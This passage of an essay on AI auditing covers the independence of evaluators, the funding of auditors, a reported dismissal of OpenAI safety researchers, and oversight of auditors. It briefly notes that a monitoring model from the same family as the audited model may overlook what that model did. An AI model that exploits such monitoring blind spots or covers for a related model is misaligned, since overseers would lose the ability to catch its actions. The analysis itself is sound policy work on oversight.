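The gift doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings. METR could hardly have investigated without OpenAI's cooperation, and the credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price. But an investigator that depends on a company for tools has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The sum is large for a non-profit with a few dozen staff. It falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit, though it covered only computing.

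If the model reading the evidence is from the same family as the model being audited, the two may share a blind spot, and the first may overlook what the second did, just as four volunteer reviews of Venice's code missed the same flaw. An auditor could test for this fairly cheaply by giving a sample of the same records to people or to another company's model.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.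 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality policy by telling an auditor exactly what the auditor needs to know. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, its employees now have to consider the risk of losing their jobs when deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question, so evaluators may hear less. Companies could limit the damage by putting in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may tell the auditor and how they can do it without asking a manager. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the highest levels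 of assurance, rewards as well.

### Who pays

Companies that pay for their own audits can choose auditors who are unlikely to embarrass them. This matters even if no auditor is corrupt, because strict auditors may get less work. But auditors can still honestly criticize the company that pays them. Meta commissioned the audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, and the auditors reported 28 issues.

Public companies also pay their own financial auditors. The best-known failure of this arrangement is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore stood to lose more than twice its audit fee if it upset Enron. In other industries, an auditor's independence commonly becomes a concern when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its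 fees. AI auditors would struggle to meet such a limit. If a firm worked only for the six companies that signed the accord, and equally for each, each would provide about 17% of its income.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies should not choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A strict auditor would then be as likely to get the next job as a lenient one.

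An experiment with pollution audits suggests that making auditors more independent could make their reports more accurate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A second auditor can also check a pollution reading much more easily than a judgement about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

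Companies with the most to hide could decline to opt in to the clearinghouse. Partisan influence could also affect its decisions about who audits whom, since, according to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to such influence.

Customers could pay instead, one of the alternatives Brundage and colleagues mention. A level 1 audit costs far too much for a single clinic, but 200 clinics that used the same model could split the cost at $1,500 to $3,000 each. They could also have the auditor ask about doses and retention, which no accord requires. The provider would still have to grant access, so the clinics would need to require that in their contracts.

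### Who checks the auditors

Better payment won't help if too few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Many people with the right knowledge also own shares in AI companies.

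Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but let other specialists who own shares take part if they disclose them. They also suggest training academic researchers and automating routine checks. Automation should help with model tests, where much of the work is repetitive, but is less likely to help with interviewing nervous engineers. California's register could worsen the shortage of auditors for a while if it excludes competent people before enough others have qualified.

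Financial auditing has far more people than AI auditing, and it has an overseer. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But the board's own inspections have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail. In Germany, auditors approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Auditors also promise only reasonable assurance, though many people assume that a clean audit rules out fraud.

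Someone would then have to check the overseer. As with attestation, the checking has to end with a party that people decide to trust, in this case probably a board whose members a government can replace. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint the members, so that no single government controls the board, and that many of the seats go to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

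The overseer could check auditors' work rather than rely on their reputations. It could give a second team the same access and have it repeat a sample of audits without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the teams disagreed about 3 audits in 20, the clinic would have a rough idea of how often an audit's conclusion depends on which team does it. Both teams could still agree and be wrong, especially if the provider had deceived them in the same way.
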